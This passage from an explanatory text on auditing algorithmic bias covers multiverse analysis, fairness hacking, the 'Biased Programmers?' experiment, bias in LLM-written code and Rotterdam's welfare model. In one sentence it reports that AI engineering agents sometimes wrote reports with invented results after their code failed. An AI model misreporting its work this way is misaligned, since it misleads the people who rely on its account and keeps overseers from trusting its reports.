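Merging groups can also make a test result hard to interpret. *Algorithmic bias in surgical risk prediction models* describes a study that used four types of model to predict which of 112,077 patients would return to hospital after bowel cancer surgery. The researchers compared how often each racial group received a favourable prediction. The rates for Black and White patients were similar enough to pass. The models failed only for "Other", a mixed category with less than 6% of the patients, some of whom the hospital may have misclassified. This result doesn't show which patients the models served badly, or whether the category itself produced the failure.

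To test how developers handled small groups, an auditor retrains the system under each option, such as merging or dropping the groups, and measures errors separately for every original group. The test cases have to include people from the merged or dropped groups. Otherwise the system may seem to improve because the people it fails are no longer in the test.

### Equally accurate models with different disparities

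Two equally accurate models can make mistakes about different people. Prison staff in Catalonia have used a tool called RisCanvi since 2009 to assess whether prisoners will reoffend. Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, trained two possible replacements on the same records. One was a points-based score that staff could add up by hand. The other used boosted decision trees, a more complex method that outside auditors had recommended. The table shows their results for 1,881 people released in 2019. Balanced accuracy is the average of the shares of reoffenders and non-reoffenders that a model classifies correctly.

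| Model | Balanced accuracy | Largest gap in false positive rates | Largest gap in false negative rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees | 70.7% | 11.4 points | 5.4 points |
| Points system | 70.0% | 2.5 points | 5.9 points |

Choosing the trees over the points system would raise accuracy by 0.7 points but more than quadruple the gap in false positives. On the training records, however, the gap was larger for the points system (30.1 points) than for the trees (17.8 points). Women made up less than 4% of all releases, so some of the group rates in the test are based on few people. The study is stronger evidence that the type of model affects the gap than that the points system is fairer.

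Singh and Castillo also searched for fairer points systems that were within 1% of the best one on the training records. The largest gap in either kind of error fell to about 5 points in the test, only slightly better than before. They collected 78 such models, all reasonable candidates for use. On average, any two agreed on 91% of prisoners, but for roughly 30% of prisoners at least one model disagreed with the rest. For those people, being classed as a likely reoffender could depend on which model the prison service adopted.

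Dai, Ravishankar and colleagues (2025), in *Be Intentional About Fairness!*, explain why fairer models can cost so little accuracy. Let $p_i$ be the true probability of a positive outcome for person $i$. The most accurate model predicts "yes" when $p_i$ is above 0.5. Reversing some of its predictions lowers expected accuracy by

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i \,\in\, \text{reversed}} |2p_i - 1|$$

Reversing a decision barely lowers accuracy when the two outcomes are almost equally likely. Suppose a bank has 1,000 applicants, 200 of them from group B, and rejects 50 people in B whose chance of repaying is 45%. Approving them all would lower accuracy by $50 \times 0.1 / 1000$, or half a percentage point, and raise B's approval rate by 25 points.

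On two of three standard datasets, Dai and colleagues could remove the difference in positive prediction rates between groups while lowering accuracy by less than half a percentage point. On the third, accuracy fell by slightly more than two points. Models they drew at random from the equally accurate ones were far less fair than the fairest, so a developer who picks a model for accuracy alone is unlikely to get a fair one.

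These figures are closer to a limit than to a forecast, because Dai and colleagues allowed any combination of yes and no answers, including combinations that no ordinary training method would produce. Their search also used group membership directly, which may be illegal in some settings. Their method can concentrate the reversals on one group. In a set of German credit records, the fairest model reversed the prediction for 11.6% of women and 3.3% of men.

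Searches with ordinary methods have also found fairer models. *Algorithmic UDAP* (2025) varied the features, the type of model and its settings, and found meaningful gains in fairness at similar accuracy. Some of its most accurate models came from runs designed to reduce disparity. However, it kept models up to 10% less accurate than the best one, and many businesses would reject a loss that large.

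Such searches matter in US discrimination law. *Allocation Multiplicity* (2025) explains that a company can defend a system with a discriminatory effect as a business necessity, but may still be liable if someone shows that a less discriminatory alternative serves the same purpose. *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (2024) cites scholars who think the company, rather than the person suing it, should have to search for alternatives.

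### Where the threshold falls

A threshold can create a disparity between groups that have the same average score. Suppose scores in groups A and B both follow a bell curve with an average of 0.5, but the software has less information about people in B, so their scores cluster more closely around that average. The standard deviation is 0.2 in A and 0.1 in B.

| Threshold | Flagged in A | Flagged in B |
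|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 84% | 98% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.7 | 16% | 2% |

At a threshold of 0.5, the two groups are flagged at equal rates. At 0.7, group B is flagged about one-seventh as often as the other group, and at 0.3 it is flagged more often. If flagged people receive extra care, nearly everyone in B misses out on it at the 0.7 threshold. The police face-recognition results changed just as sharply between thresholds of 0.8 and 0.9.

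The threshold is the easiest choice to test because the scores already exist. The auditor recomputes each group's rates at every threshold the organisation might plausibly use and plots them. She should also ask who sets the threshold and when. It often depends on the budget, as when an agency can afford to check only 10% of claims, and a manager may change it long after the fairness audit. An audit at one threshold is little guide to how the system will treat each group at another, so a report on Amsterdam's model has to state the threshold used.

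### Multiverse analysis

Testing one choice at a time can miss combinations. A threshold that is harmless with one type of model might be harmful with another. A *multiverse analysis* involves building the system under every combination of plausible choices and measuring how much each choice, alone or together with others, changes the disparity. Psychologists developed the method to check whether a finding holds under other reasonable ways of analysing the same data.

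Simson, Pfisterer and Kern (2024), in *One Model Many Scores*, adapted it to fairness. They used US census data on people under 65 with incomes below $30,000, and trained models to predict who had public health insurance. They listed nine decisions:

| Decision | Options |
|---|---|
| Features to leave out | none; race; sex; both |
| Racial groups to leave out of training | none; the smallest; the two smallest; all but the two largest; "some other race" |
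| Scale of numerical features | original; standardised |
| Age | exact; ten-year bands; three equal groups; four equal groups |
| Income | exact; $10,000 bands; three equal groups; four equal groups |
| Coding of ordered categories | separate columns; ranks |
| Model | logistic regression; elastic net; random forest; gradient boosting |
| Split into training and test data | random; balanced by outcome; balanced by race; balanced by both |
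| Threshold | a score of 0.5; the lowest 10%; the lowest 25% |

Multiplying the numbers of options gives 61,440 combinations, which Simson and colleagues call universes. They trained a model in each and gave it a fairness score:

$$\Delta = \max\Bigl\{\max_{g,h}\,|TPR_g - TPR_h|,\;\; \max_{g,h}\,|FPR_g - FPR_h|\Bigr\}$$

Here $g$ and $h$ run over all the racial groups. A score of 0 means the groups have equal true positive rates and equal false positive rates, and 1 is the worst possible result.

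The fairness scores covered the whole range from 0 to 1. Their correlation with accuracy was only 0.19, and many models that performed about equally well had very different fairness scores.

To see which decisions were responsible, Simson and colleagues divided the variance of the score into parts:

$$V = \sum_j V_j + \sum_{j<k} V_{jk} + \dots$$

$V_j$ is the variance that comes from decision $j$ alone, and $V_{jk}$ is the extra variance from particular pairings of $j$ and $k$. Nine decisions produce 511 such terms, and three of them accounted for 77% of the variance: how the team split the data into training and test sets (37.5%), the combination of the split and the threshold (31.3%), and the threshold alone (8.1%). No other term reached 1%. Leaving out race or sex made little difference by itself, which fits the argument about proxies.

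Flagging the lowest 10% produced the least fair models when the team balanced the split by outcome, but the fairest on average under the other three ways of splitting. An auditor who tested thresholds with only one kind of split could have reached either conclusion, and would have missed that the result depends on the split.

Surprisingly, a step as technical as the split matters most, and one likely reason is the size of the smallest groups. The smallest racial group made up only 0.01% of the data. If only two people from a group in the test data have public insurance, that group's true positive rate can only be 0%, 50% or 100%, and the fairness score depends on the most extreme group. The split decides who is in the test data as well as the training data, so some of its effect may come from the measurement rather than the models. Simson and colleagues repeated the whole analysis with five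 random seeds and got very similar results. A single unlucky split is therefore an unlikely explanation, but repeating the analysis doesn't remove the problem of tiny groups.

Simson and colleagues recommend using the results to find the decisions that deserve a closer look. The best score alone is not a good reason to choose a universe, because a model that gives everyone the same answer also scores a perfect 0.

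### One model, many fairness scores

In their second study, Simson and colleagues kept each model the same and changed only how they evaluated it. They varied three things: whether to compare all racial groups separately or only White people with everyone else, whether to leave small groups out of the test, and whether to use all the test data or a subset, such as only people in Los Angeles or only US citizens. This gave 28 ways to evaluate each model.

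For 94.5% of the models, the fairness score varied by at least 0.9 across the 28 evaluations, and for 5.8% it ranged from 0 to 1. Simson and colleagues looked closely at two models, which scored 1.0 and 0.64 under the original evaluation. Both could score a perfect 0 under a different evaluation. A company could therefore present a discriminatory model as fair without changing it, a practice Simson and colleagues call *fairness hacking*.

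Merging groups is an easy way to hide a disparity. Suppose a system correctly identifies 80% of eligible White applicants, 90% of 200 eligible Asian applicants and 60% of 100 eligible Black applicants. These rates differ by up to 30 percentage points. Merging the Asian and Black applicants into one minority group gives a combined rate of $(180 + 60)/300$, or 80%, the same as the rate for White applicants.

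Evaluation choices can also unintentionally create an apparent disparity. The pilot for *AgentFairBench* (2026), a test of discrimination by language-model agents, compared the spread of scores across six groups with the difference between two identical calls to the model. The spread across groups was 2.4 times as large, which the researchers took as evidence of disparity. But the spread of six random numbers is on average about 2.25 times the spread of two, so chance alone explained most of the result. With the correct comparison, 22 results that had been above the noise level were at or below it. The fairness score in the multiverse study has a similar weakness, because the largest gap among many small groups usually exceeds the gap between two large ones.

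The developer should fix the fairness measure, the groups and the test population before anyone sees results, then publish the scores under the other reasonable evaluations too. Readers can then see when a system looks fair under only two of 28 evaluations, which they could not see if the developer reported only those two.

### Cost and blind spot

A full multiverse analysis takes a lot of computing because the team must train tens of thousands of models. Simson and colleagues found that a random 1% of the universes, about 600 models, was enough to identify the most important decisions. The estimated importances had a correlation of 0.996 with those from the full analysis. The small sample was much worse at ranking the minor decisions, with a rank correlation of 0.53, but few auditors will need that ranking. Varying only the evaluation takes even less computing because it requires no retraining.

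The more serious limit is that the method tests only the options somebody listed. Its measure of importance also depends on the list, since adding one extreme threshold would make the choice of threshold look more important. All 61,440 universes predicted the same target. A multiverse built that way around the health-cost tool could have varied the features, the model and the threshold without revealing the main fault, unless someone had listed illness as an alternative target to cost. Developers with different backgrounds might list different options, and an auditor can widen the list by asking the people a system scores, and the staff who use it, what it should predict.

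## Testing whether the programmers themselves matter

The health-cost tool passed over sick Black patients because its developers chose to predict cost. This doesn't show that the developers were prejudiced, or that other people in their place would have chosen differently. There were sensible reasons to predict cost, and a team of Black engineers might have picked the same target. The claim that a programmer's background or prejudice causes bias needs its own evidence, beyond evidence that design choices do.

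A multiverse analysis can't show whether the programmers themselves matter, because it varies the choices and leaves out the people who make them. To test that, a researcher has to give many programmers the same job and the same records, then check whether the bias in their programs depends on who wrote each one.

### An experiment with 400 engineers

Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Biased Programmers?* with about 400 machine-learning engineers. Each engineer wrote a program to predict people's maths performance from the kind of biographical details found on a job application, then applied it to 20,000 new people. The data came from an international survey of adult skills that included a standardised test, so the researchers knew everyone's real score.

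Most of the engineers were attending a machine-learning bootcamp at a research university, where the task was graded homework. They had worked for 1.2 years on average. Another 60 were freelancers with an average of 3.9 years' experience. The researchers randomly assigned each engineer to one of four conditions:

1. Skewed training data, selected in a way that was biased against women. This was the control group.
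2. Representative training data.
3. The skewed data, plus a plain-language reminder that algorithms can be biased.
4. The skewed data, the reminder, and a short, jargon-free paper on how to correct for a skewed sample.

According to the preregistration, *Biased Programmers?* (Cowgill and Dell'Acqua, 2019), the researchers graded all the programs on the same representative group, so engineers who corrected for the skew would score better. Within each condition, they varied the accuracy students needed to pass and the extra credit they could earn. The 20,000 cases included paired inputs that differed only in gender. Like some participants in the hiring experiment, the engineers took an implicit association test, but theirs was about gender and careers.

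Cowgill and colleagues found that skewed data caused most of the bias in the programs they studied. They found no evidence that female engineers, minority engineers or engineers with low implicit-bias scores wrote less biased programs than the rest.

About a third of the benefit of representative data came from changes in the engineers' behaviour. Engineers who received such data worked more hours and responded more strongly to incentives, probably because an extra hour of work achieves more when the data are good. An auditor who reruns the old code on better data would miss this effect, and in this experiment would have seen only about two-thirds of the benefit.

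The finding that data matter more than programmers depends partly on how the experiment was designed. The researchers decided how skewed the data would be, and a milder skew would have caused less bias. They also set the target, so no engineer could choose a bad one, as happened with the health-cost tool. The experiment therefore compares a serious data fault with the differences between programmers that remain after someone else has made the most important decision, the choice of target.

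Only about 5% of the engineers were Black or Latino, or roughly 20 people across four conditions, so the study could easily have missed a real difference in their programs. The comparison between men and women is stronger because 29% of the engineers were women. The researchers planned to hire 200 freelancers but recruited 60, so the results mostly describe people early in their careers.

### Reminders and guidance

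The reminder made programs more accurate, but mainly by reducing variance and not bias. Suppose the engineers' predictions for women are off by $b$ points on average, and individual engineers' predictions scatter around that average with variance $\sigma^2$. Then

$$\text{expected squared error} = b^2 + \sigma^2$$

If predictions for women are 5 points too low on average and their variance is 100, the expected squared error is 125. A reminder that cut the variance to 60 would reduce the error to 85, a large gain in accuracy, but the predictions would still be 5 points too low on average. In this invented example, a manager who looked only at accuracy could think the reminder had fixed the bias.

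Engineers who understood the technical guidance reduced bias, but most didn't understand it, and the resulting programs were worse than those of engineers who got only the reminder. The researchers randomised only who received the guidance, so the engineers who understood it may simply have been better programmers. Teaching it more thoroughly might therefore help less than the results suggest.

In *‘It wasn’t me’* (Román Almánzar, Grüning and Edinger‑Schons, 2024), 263 programmers in the United States read an account stressing either that people direct technology or that it develops beyond human control. Those who read the first account expressed a stronger intention to correct bias in AI. The effect was concentrated among programmers who were more comfortable with inequality between groups, since the others already had strong intentions whichever account they read. The study measured stated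 intentions, though, and the engineers who ignored the technical guidance show that good intentions may achieve little without the skill or time to act on them.

### Why it helps when errors differ

The engineers' backgrounds did affect which mistakes they made. Two men's prediction errors were more likely to be correlated, so averaging their programs' predictions tended to preserve the shared mistakes. Averaging the predictions of a man's program and a woman's improved accuracy, because hers was equally good but wrong about different people.

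If two programs have the same average error $b$ and the same variance $\sigma^2$, and their errors have a correlation of $\rho$, the average of their predictions has

$$\text{expected squared error} = b^2 + \sigma^2 \, \frac{1+\rho}{2}$$

With the earlier numbers, a pair with a correlation of 0.8 has an expected squared error of 115, and the mixed pair, with a correlation of 0.2, has one of 85. The mixed pair is more accurate, but $b^2$ is 25 for both pairs because averaging can't remove an error that both programs share. If men and women write equally biased programs, a mixed pair will predict more accurately but be just as biased on average.

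VentureBeat misinterpreted the experiment's findings and had to correct the headline and text of its report. According to the corrected version, individuals were about equally biased, and men were more likely to make the same errors as each other.

### Where to put the letter H

In the maths experiment, the engineers knew exactly what to predict and how the researchers would mark it. *Studying human‑to‑computer bias transference* (Johansen, Pedersen and Johansen, 2021) tested the opposite situation, in which the instructions are incomplete. About 300 people imagined that they were programming a children's puzzle. The letters A, E and F stood to the left of a vertical line, and B, C, D and G to the right. The player had to place the letter H, and the participant had to decide which side the game would reward. The instructions deliberately didn't say which side was correct.

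Participants tended to give one of three reasons. Some put H on the left to even out the two sides, since the left had three letters and the right had four. Others put it on the left because its lines are straight, like those of A, E and F. Others saw a sequence in the placement of the letters and continued it by putting H on the right.

Psychology students favoured balance and computer science students favoured the sequence, a statistically significant difference ($\chi^2 = 8.17$, $N = 71$, $p = 0.004$). In the control groups, 58% of psychology students and 21% of computer science students gave balance as their reason, although each of those groups had only about a dozen usable answers. People from the arts mentioned the shapes of the letters more often than the other two groups, but most of them still chose the sequence.

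The researchers also tried to influence the choice by having participants read a short story before the task about the philosopher who supposedly invented the puzzle. In one version his life was full of "harmony and balance", in another "aesthetics and beauty", and in a third "order and structure". A control version left such words out. Among those who read the first version, 43% gave balance as their reason, compared with 28% of the control group, but none of the story's effects was statistically significant.

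The evidence that background affects programs is weaker than it looks from the $p$-value, because the groups took the survey under different conditions. The computer science students took it in a logic class and could choose their reason from a list. The psychology students took it wherever they liked and had to explain their reasons without a list, and the researchers discarded about 42% of these explanations because they couldn't interpret them. Some of the difference between the groups may come from the setting or the discarded answers.

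Solving this puzzle is also very different from building a working system. Nobody wrote any code, no reviewer or test could reject a bad choice, and the researchers picked a puzzle that only habit or chance could decide. "Cultural background" meant a person's field of study or work, not the society they grew up in. Johansen and colleagues call the study a first step and say there are obvious limits to how far its conclusions generalize.

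Still, real specifications have gaps like the one in the puzzle. If a welfare agency doesn't define "household" when it asks for a program that checks household income, the programmer may use whatever definition seems natural to her. Testing may not reveal the problem, because the person who writes the tests may share her definition.

### Do diverse teams build fairer systems?

The two studies' results are consistent if a programmer's background matters mainly when the instructions leave a choice open and nothing measures the result. That is a reasonable guess, but neither study tested it. A direct test would ask engineers from different backgrounds to choose what a tool like the health-cost one should predict, and count how many in each group chose cost.

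One argument for diverse teams is that women and people from minorities will notice bias against their own groups and remove it. The maths experiment doesn't support this, at least for well-specified tasks. A company that hires a woman and expects her code to be fairer to women is relying on an effect that the researchers looked for and didn't find. (Fair hiring is a good reason to recruit her anyway.)

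The argument that people from different groups make different mistakes has better support. But the gain came from averaging separately written programs. Most teams write one program together, and a junior engineer who sees a problem may be overruled or never mention it. To get this benefit, a company could have two people build the model independently, then examine the cases where the two versions disagree.

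A third argument is that a more varied team will ask better questions about what to predict and whom to include. The letter puzzle slightly supports this, but the maths experiment couldn't test it because the researchers had already made those decisions.

Even when people's beliefs affect their choices, the final result may not change much. *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026) re-examines a project in which 72 teams of social scientists tested the same hypothesis. The researchers' views on immigration were related to how they designed their analyses. But 2 of the 24 teams most opposed to immigration concluded that the data supported the hypothesis, as did 2 of the 24 neutral teams.

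An auditor should therefore not treat a team's make-up as evidence for or against bias in its system. It is more useful to find the decisions the specification left open, ask who made each one, and test whether a different choice would change the disparity.

### When a language model writes the code

Much of this evidence concerns people who wrote their own code, but developers now have language models write much of it. Researchers can test this generated code with paired inputs, as they would a finished decision-support system. In *Social Bias in LLM-Generated Code*, Rabbi, Ling and colleagues (2026) asked four models to complete 343 short programs that make decisions such as who qualifies for a benefit or suits a job. They counted a program as biased if changing only a sensitive attribute, such as race, religion or age, changed its answer. In one example, the code rejected transgender people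 as journalists.

The researchers then added a request to think step by step and ensure fairness. In another version, they also told the model that it was "a fair and impartial code developer". The table shows the share of biased programs under each prompt, and which racial groups each model's code favoured when it was biased by race.

| Model | No mention of fairness | Step by step, fairly | The same, as a "fair" developer | Favoured groups |
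|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 60.6% | 72.7% | 68.7% | Black |
| Codechat-bison | 40.1% | 55.5% | 49.1% | White |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 36.3% | 36.7% | 48.8% | Hispanic and Asian |
| CodeLlama 70B | 28.3% | 25.7% | 25.1% | Asian |

Asking for fairness made most models' code worse. The totals include bias by age, employment status and education, so they sound more alarming than they should to a reader thinking mainly of race and gender. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, 19% of programs were biased by race and 21% by gender. All four models are far behind those that developers now use.

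Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Reasoning Shapes Social Bias in LLM-Generated Code?*, tested nine models on hiring, college admissions and medical treatment, and got a different result. When the models reasoned before writing, the average share of biased programs fell from 64% to 40%, but a measure of code quality also fell, from 0.72 to 0.59. Their prompts did not mention fairness, and the models, tasks and method of detecting bias also differed, so it is unclear why reasoning helped in one study and hurt in the other.

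In *Measuring and Mitigating Bias in Code Generated by Large Language Models* (2026), Chen, Tang and Storer found that bias remained common in code that GPT-4o and Gemini wrote for credit and income decisions, even after they tried four remedies. One of their prompts told the model to use every listed attribute, including age and sex. When a model follows such a prompt, the person who wrote it has chosen to use those attributes.

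Real decision-support systems more often learn from data than follow hand-written rules. Bui, Heilmann and colleagues (2026), in *From If-Statements to ML Pipelines*, asked ten models to write code that trains a predictor, and let them choose the inputs. The models included sensitive attributes about 88% of the time, compared with about 59% when they wrote simple if-then rules for the same tasks. They weren't keeping every input. Llama 3.3 70B kept 89% of the sensitive attributes but only 11% of irrelevant ones such as favourite colour. A general instruction to avoid biased code did little to change this.

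Bui and colleagues treat any such inclusion as a risk of discrimination but acknowledge that the trained system may not be biased. In the bowel cancer model, including race improved predictions for Black patients. The 88% therefore measures how often the models made one design choice, whether or not it harmed anyone. It also doesn't show that models are worse than people, since no human programmers did the same tasks.

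*Be Fair! Can Machine Learning Engineering Agents Adhere to Fairness Constraints?* (Richter, Stoyanovich and Schelter, 2026) comes closest to repeating the maths experiment with machines. The researchers asked two AI agents to build software that recognises skin cancer in photographs, and compared the results with software written by experts. Each agent ran seven times with each of four instructions: the task alone, a request to be fair across skin tones, a definition of the fairness measure, and that definition plus a list of techniques.

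None of the instructions reliably made the software fairer, and the experts' versions were fairer and more accurate. The human engineers had mostly ignored their technical guidance, but one agent, AIDE, used fairness techniques in all seven runs where the instructions suggested them. It often gave more weight to skin tones with fewer pictures, but this didn't help because the software was often little better than chance at recognising cancer on the darkest skin. The agents used 2025 models such as GPT-4.1, and newer ones may do better. Some runs produced reports with invented results after the code had failed, so an auditor should rerun an agent's code before relying on its account of fairness.

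A separate check seems to work better than asking for fairness in general terms. Rabbi and colleagues added agents that decided beforehand which attributes the task needed, then reviewed the finished code and rewrote any part that used other attributes. This cut the share of biased programs by 65% and made the code more accurate, but they tested it only with GPT-3.5 Turbo. *FairAgent* (Dai and Zhang, 2025) also reports improvements from an agent designed to find and correct bias in a dataset.

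When a model writes the code, "programmer bias" no longer refers to one person's background. By the sorting rule, a bad line of code is still a developer choice, because different code would fix it. But the model's habits come from its training, and the person who asked for the code may not notice the choice. That person's prompt can still influence it. *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* reports that a prejudiced prompt changed how coding agents designed their analyses but had little effect on their conclusions. One agent supported the hypothesis in 5 of 20 runs instead of 2, and the other in 4 instead of 3. These differences could easily be chance.

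The larger change may be that many teams now share one programmer. If $m$ programs have errors with the same average $b$, variance $\sigma^2$ and correlation $\rho$, averaging them gives

$$\text{expected squared error} = b^2 + \sigma^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{m}\right)$$

With the earlier numbers, ten programs with a correlation of 0.2 have an expected squared error of 53. If the same model wrote all ten and their correlation is 0.95, the error is 120.5, barely better than the 125 for one program. Ten teams with very different members could therefore lose most of the benefit of their differences by using the same model. Using several models might restore some of that benefit, since the four in the table favoured different racial groups, but nobody in these studies tested this.

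When a model writes the code, an auditor can repeat the project from scratch, which she can't do with a human engineer who remembers the first attempt. She can give the model the same specification 100 times, then change one sentence and give it the new version another 100 times. If the target or the inputs change with that sentence, she has found a choice that the specification left open.

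## Testing categories and rules for cultural assumptions

A programmer who isn't given a definition of "household" will use her own. More often, a definition already exists on a form or in a database older than the software, and the system inherits any cultural assumptions in it without a developer choosing them.

Cultural assumptions can affect a scoring system even without a language model. An agency may record how many partners a claimant has had but not how many hours she spends caring for her mother. It may sort people by a list that fits only some of them, like the Spanish list of occupations with no entry for homemakers. Or it may treat something as suspicious that many people consider normal, such as three generations sharing a flat.

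### Why accuracy tests can miss the problem

Suppose a welfare agency requires claimants to report housemates, and counts any adult who stays longer than a month as one. Its software flags 70 claims in group B, and investigators find an unreported housemate in 63 of them, so 90% of the flags are correct by this definition. But in 45 of those 63 cases, the housemate is a relative on a long visit, whom families in group B regard as a guest. If guests don't count as housemates, only 18 of the 70 flags (26%) are correct.

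Both calculations use the same software and the same facts, so the difference between the two figures shows how much the system's apparent accuracy depends on the agency's definition. It doesn't prove that the definition is wrong, since a relative who stays for months may well share the rent. As with the depression questionnaires, an auditor who relies on the investigators' findings will see only the first figure, because those findings use the agency's definition.

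### From a list of categories to a test

*Category analysis* is the study of the norms built into a classification. An auditor can combine it with a test of the scores:

1. List the categories. These include every input and the values it can take, the definition of the label, and the threshold. She should also note relevant facts that the system leaves out.
2. Trace where each one came from. The source may be a law, an old form, a contractor or caseworkers' habits, and the original purpose may have had nothing to do with prediction.
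3. Ask who would define it differently. The people whom the system scores are a good place to start. The auditor writes down their definition precisely enough to apply it to a case.
4. Test the effect. She changes the category in every record and counts how many scores cross the threshold. If people dispute the label itself, she relabels a sample under the other definition and recalculates the error rates, as in the housemate example.

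She needs the last step to tell whether an input affects who gets investigated or is a harmless leftover, and the earlier steps to judge whether anyone should object to it.

### The categories in Rotterdam's model

Rotterdam, in the Netherlands, pays welfare to about 30,000 people and re-examines some of them each year. Between 2017 and 2021 it used a model, built with help from the consultancy Accenture, to choose many of the people to re-examine. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, spent nearly two years obtaining the model, its code and its training data. The city had refused to release the training data, but officials accidentally included it in the source code of some charts, according to Feathers in *It Takes a Small Miracle to Learn Basic Facts About Government Algorithms*.

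The model used 315 inputs and 500 decision trees to give each person a score between 0 and 1. The city sent people in the top tenth of scores for investigation, typically 1,000 to 1,500 a year. Some had to produce bank statements, and others had home visits in which investigators reportedly counted toothbrushes.

The model's inputs included age, sex, neighbourhood and relationship length. About 20 concerned language, such as fluency in Dutch and whether the person had passed the language requirement for welfare recipients. Others recorded caseworkers' opinions, including comments on appearance. *Risicoprofilering heronderzoek bijstandsuitkering* (El Aazani, Dechesne and colleagues, 2023) reports that free-text notes entered the model only as present or absent. A compliment and a complaint would therefore have produced the same input.

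Gemeente Rotterdam's *Rapport project analytics uitkeringsfraude* (2018), the city's report on the project, explains that the team did not try to predict deliberate fraud because it could not always establish intent from its records. Instead, it labelled a past case unlawful if the city had reclaimed money, or had ended or adjusted the benefit. Someone who misread a form therefore got the same label as someone who hid a job. As written, the rule also treated an increase in benefit the same as a decrease.

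Tracing how a category was recorded can also show that what looks like prejudice has another cause. An early version of the model linked unlawful benefits to people whose recorded home was "Suriname" or "Breda". The link to Suriname looked like prejudice against migrants, but the team realised that staff had probably corrected both kinds of address after an investigation found that the person lived elsewhere. The model was therefore using the result of the investigation to predict that same result. The team fixed this by reconstructing what the city had known before each investigation began.

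In a letter to the city council, FNV and Platform Burgerrechten (2021), a trade union federation and a civil-rights group, defined the problem differently. They asked the city to help recipients with their paperwork instead of profiling them with fraud algorithms. Poor Dutch would then be a reason to contact someone and offer help, rather than a reason to suspect them of cheating.

### Two copies of every record

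Lighthouse Reports tested the inputs with a version of the paired-input test. To test sex, the reporters copied the entire training set twice, made everyone a man in one copy and a woman in the other, and ran both through the model. If $s(x_i, a)$ is the score of person $i$ with the attribute set to $a$, and $t$ is the threshold, the effect of changing $b$ to $a$ is

$$R = \frac{\text{number of people with } s(x_i, a) > t}{\text{number of people with } s(x_i, b) > t}$$

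The reporters set the threshold $t$ so that 10% of the original records scored above it. When they recorded everyone as a woman, 11.3% scored above it, and when they recorded everyone as a man, 9.0% did. Being recorded as a woman therefore made a person about 1.25 times as likely to be flagged.

The reporters also compared real men and women in the training data, who differed in other characteristics too. Women's average score was only 0.01 higher than men's, compared with almost 0.02 in the two-copy test, which changed only the sex. Other inputs partly offset the penalty for being a woman. In an artificial dataset the reporters built to resemble the real one, the model flagged men slightly more often overall, even though changing only a person's sex from male to female still raised their score.

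Parenthood showed the opposite pattern. Parents' share of the high-risk group was almost 1.7 times their share of the training data. When the reporters changed everyone's record to show one child and left everything else the same, the share of people flagged as high-risk was only 1.09 times the normal 10%. Most of the difference therefore came from characteristics that tend to go with parenthood, such as having been in a relationship.

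Language had the largest of these effects. People with poor Dutch were 2.22 times as likely to be flagged as people with good Dutch. This figure isn't directly comparable with the 1.25 for sex, because the reporters changed several language inputs together. That was sensible, since those inputs usually vary together in real people, but it gave language more chances to affect the score. Results also differed among migrants. Turkish speakers, like Dutch speakers, were under-represented among those flagged.

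The effects of different characteristics can add up. When the reporters compared a copy in which everyone was a migrant mother with one in which everyone was a single Dutch man, people in the first were more than five times as likely to be flagged. Some people in these copies are implausible, such as a pensioner with a toddler, so the model's scores for them mean little. The reporters found more than 130 rules linking one input to another and tried to respect them, but this doesn't entirely solve the problem.

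The city withheld the labels, so the reporters couldn't check whether the women flagged had broken the rules as often as the men flagged, or whether honest people in one group were wrongly flagged more often. Even with labels, they would have needed results from people chosen at random, because many cases in the training data came from tips and themed investigations. As a result, about half the people in that data had broken a rule, compared with about 21% in a random sample. Results from a random sample would still have depended on the city's definition of unlawful.

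An ordinary data fault may have distorted how the model used age, its most important input. Younger people scored higher, but the training data included only 52 people under 27, when a representative set would have had about 880. More records might have changed the penalty for being young, but they would not settle whether a failed language test should count against anyone.

### Could history have given a warning?

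The reporters needed the finished model for their test, but *Motherhood in the Datafied Welfare State* (Van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes, 2025) argues that the city could have found the problem before launch by reading the model's list of inputs alongside the history of Dutch welfare.

Van Schie and colleagues begin their history with welfare systems designed around a male breadwinner and his wife, which subjected mothers in other kinds of families to moral scrutiny. In the 1970s, publicly funded research on Surinamese and Antillean families linked Black kinship, single motherhood and reliance on welfare. Later reforms tied benefits to efforts to find work, while politicians increasingly treated migrants' cultures as obstacles to integration. Van Schie and colleagues then identify 14 of the model's inputs, including age at first childbirth, number of children, past partners and progress in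 Dutch. From these they infer that the city was most suspicious of women with a migration background who had children young and had more of them than average.

This is a good explanation of why a city might have such data. An engineer who sees "age at first childbirth" as one more column could learn from it that officials have judged mothers by such facts before. As a prediction, though, the argument benefits from hindsight. The chapter opens with the reporters' finding about migrant mothers, and a reader who knows the answer can usually find 14 inputs out of 315 that fit it. The list also gives only the importance of each input, not whether it raises or lowers the score. Number of children has an importance of 10.85 on a scale where age has 100, but a model that rated large families as lower risk could produce the same number.

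The city's 2017 pilot shows how a forecast based on past data might have gone wrong. The table compares all recipients with the 151 people who were investigated because of their high scores.

| | High-risk group | All recipients |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 44% | 53% |
| Average age | 35 | 46 |
| Shared living costs with other adults | 56% | 11% |
| Investigated before | 100% | 41% |

The group at the top of the list was younger and more male than average, which would have surprised someone expecting mothers. This was an earlier version of the model, and other inputs could have hidden a penalty for being a woman, as they did in the reporters' artificial data. Still, the pilot gives little support to the idea that history alone would have identified the people at greatest risk.

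A weaker version of the claim has better evidence. In April 2021, two years before the reporters published, *gekleurde technologie*, a report by Rotterdam's court of audit (Rekenkamer Rotterdam), warned that using low literacy as an input could bias the results. The model had already been in use for years, but city staff had the list of inputs from the start and could have raised the same concern.

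Van Schie and colleagues also say that numerical audits are often difficult before launch. This is true for outsiders, but developers can run a two-copy test as soon as they have trained a model. Rotterdam's code contained a script to check whether the model over-selected people by sex, age, district or relationship status, but the city confirmed to Lighthouse Reports that nobody had used the script. Rotterdam suspended the model in 2021 after similar internal checks found bias that the city couldn't remove.

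To test category analysis fairly, researchers could give historians the inputs of several unexamined models and ask which ones would raise a particular group's scores. The historians would write down their answers before anyone ran the models. If each answer is "raises" or "lowers", someone guessing would get 15 or more out of 20 right only about 2% of the time. Until someone runs this test, category analysis is more useful for deciding what to test than as a substitute for testing.

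### When careful readers disagree

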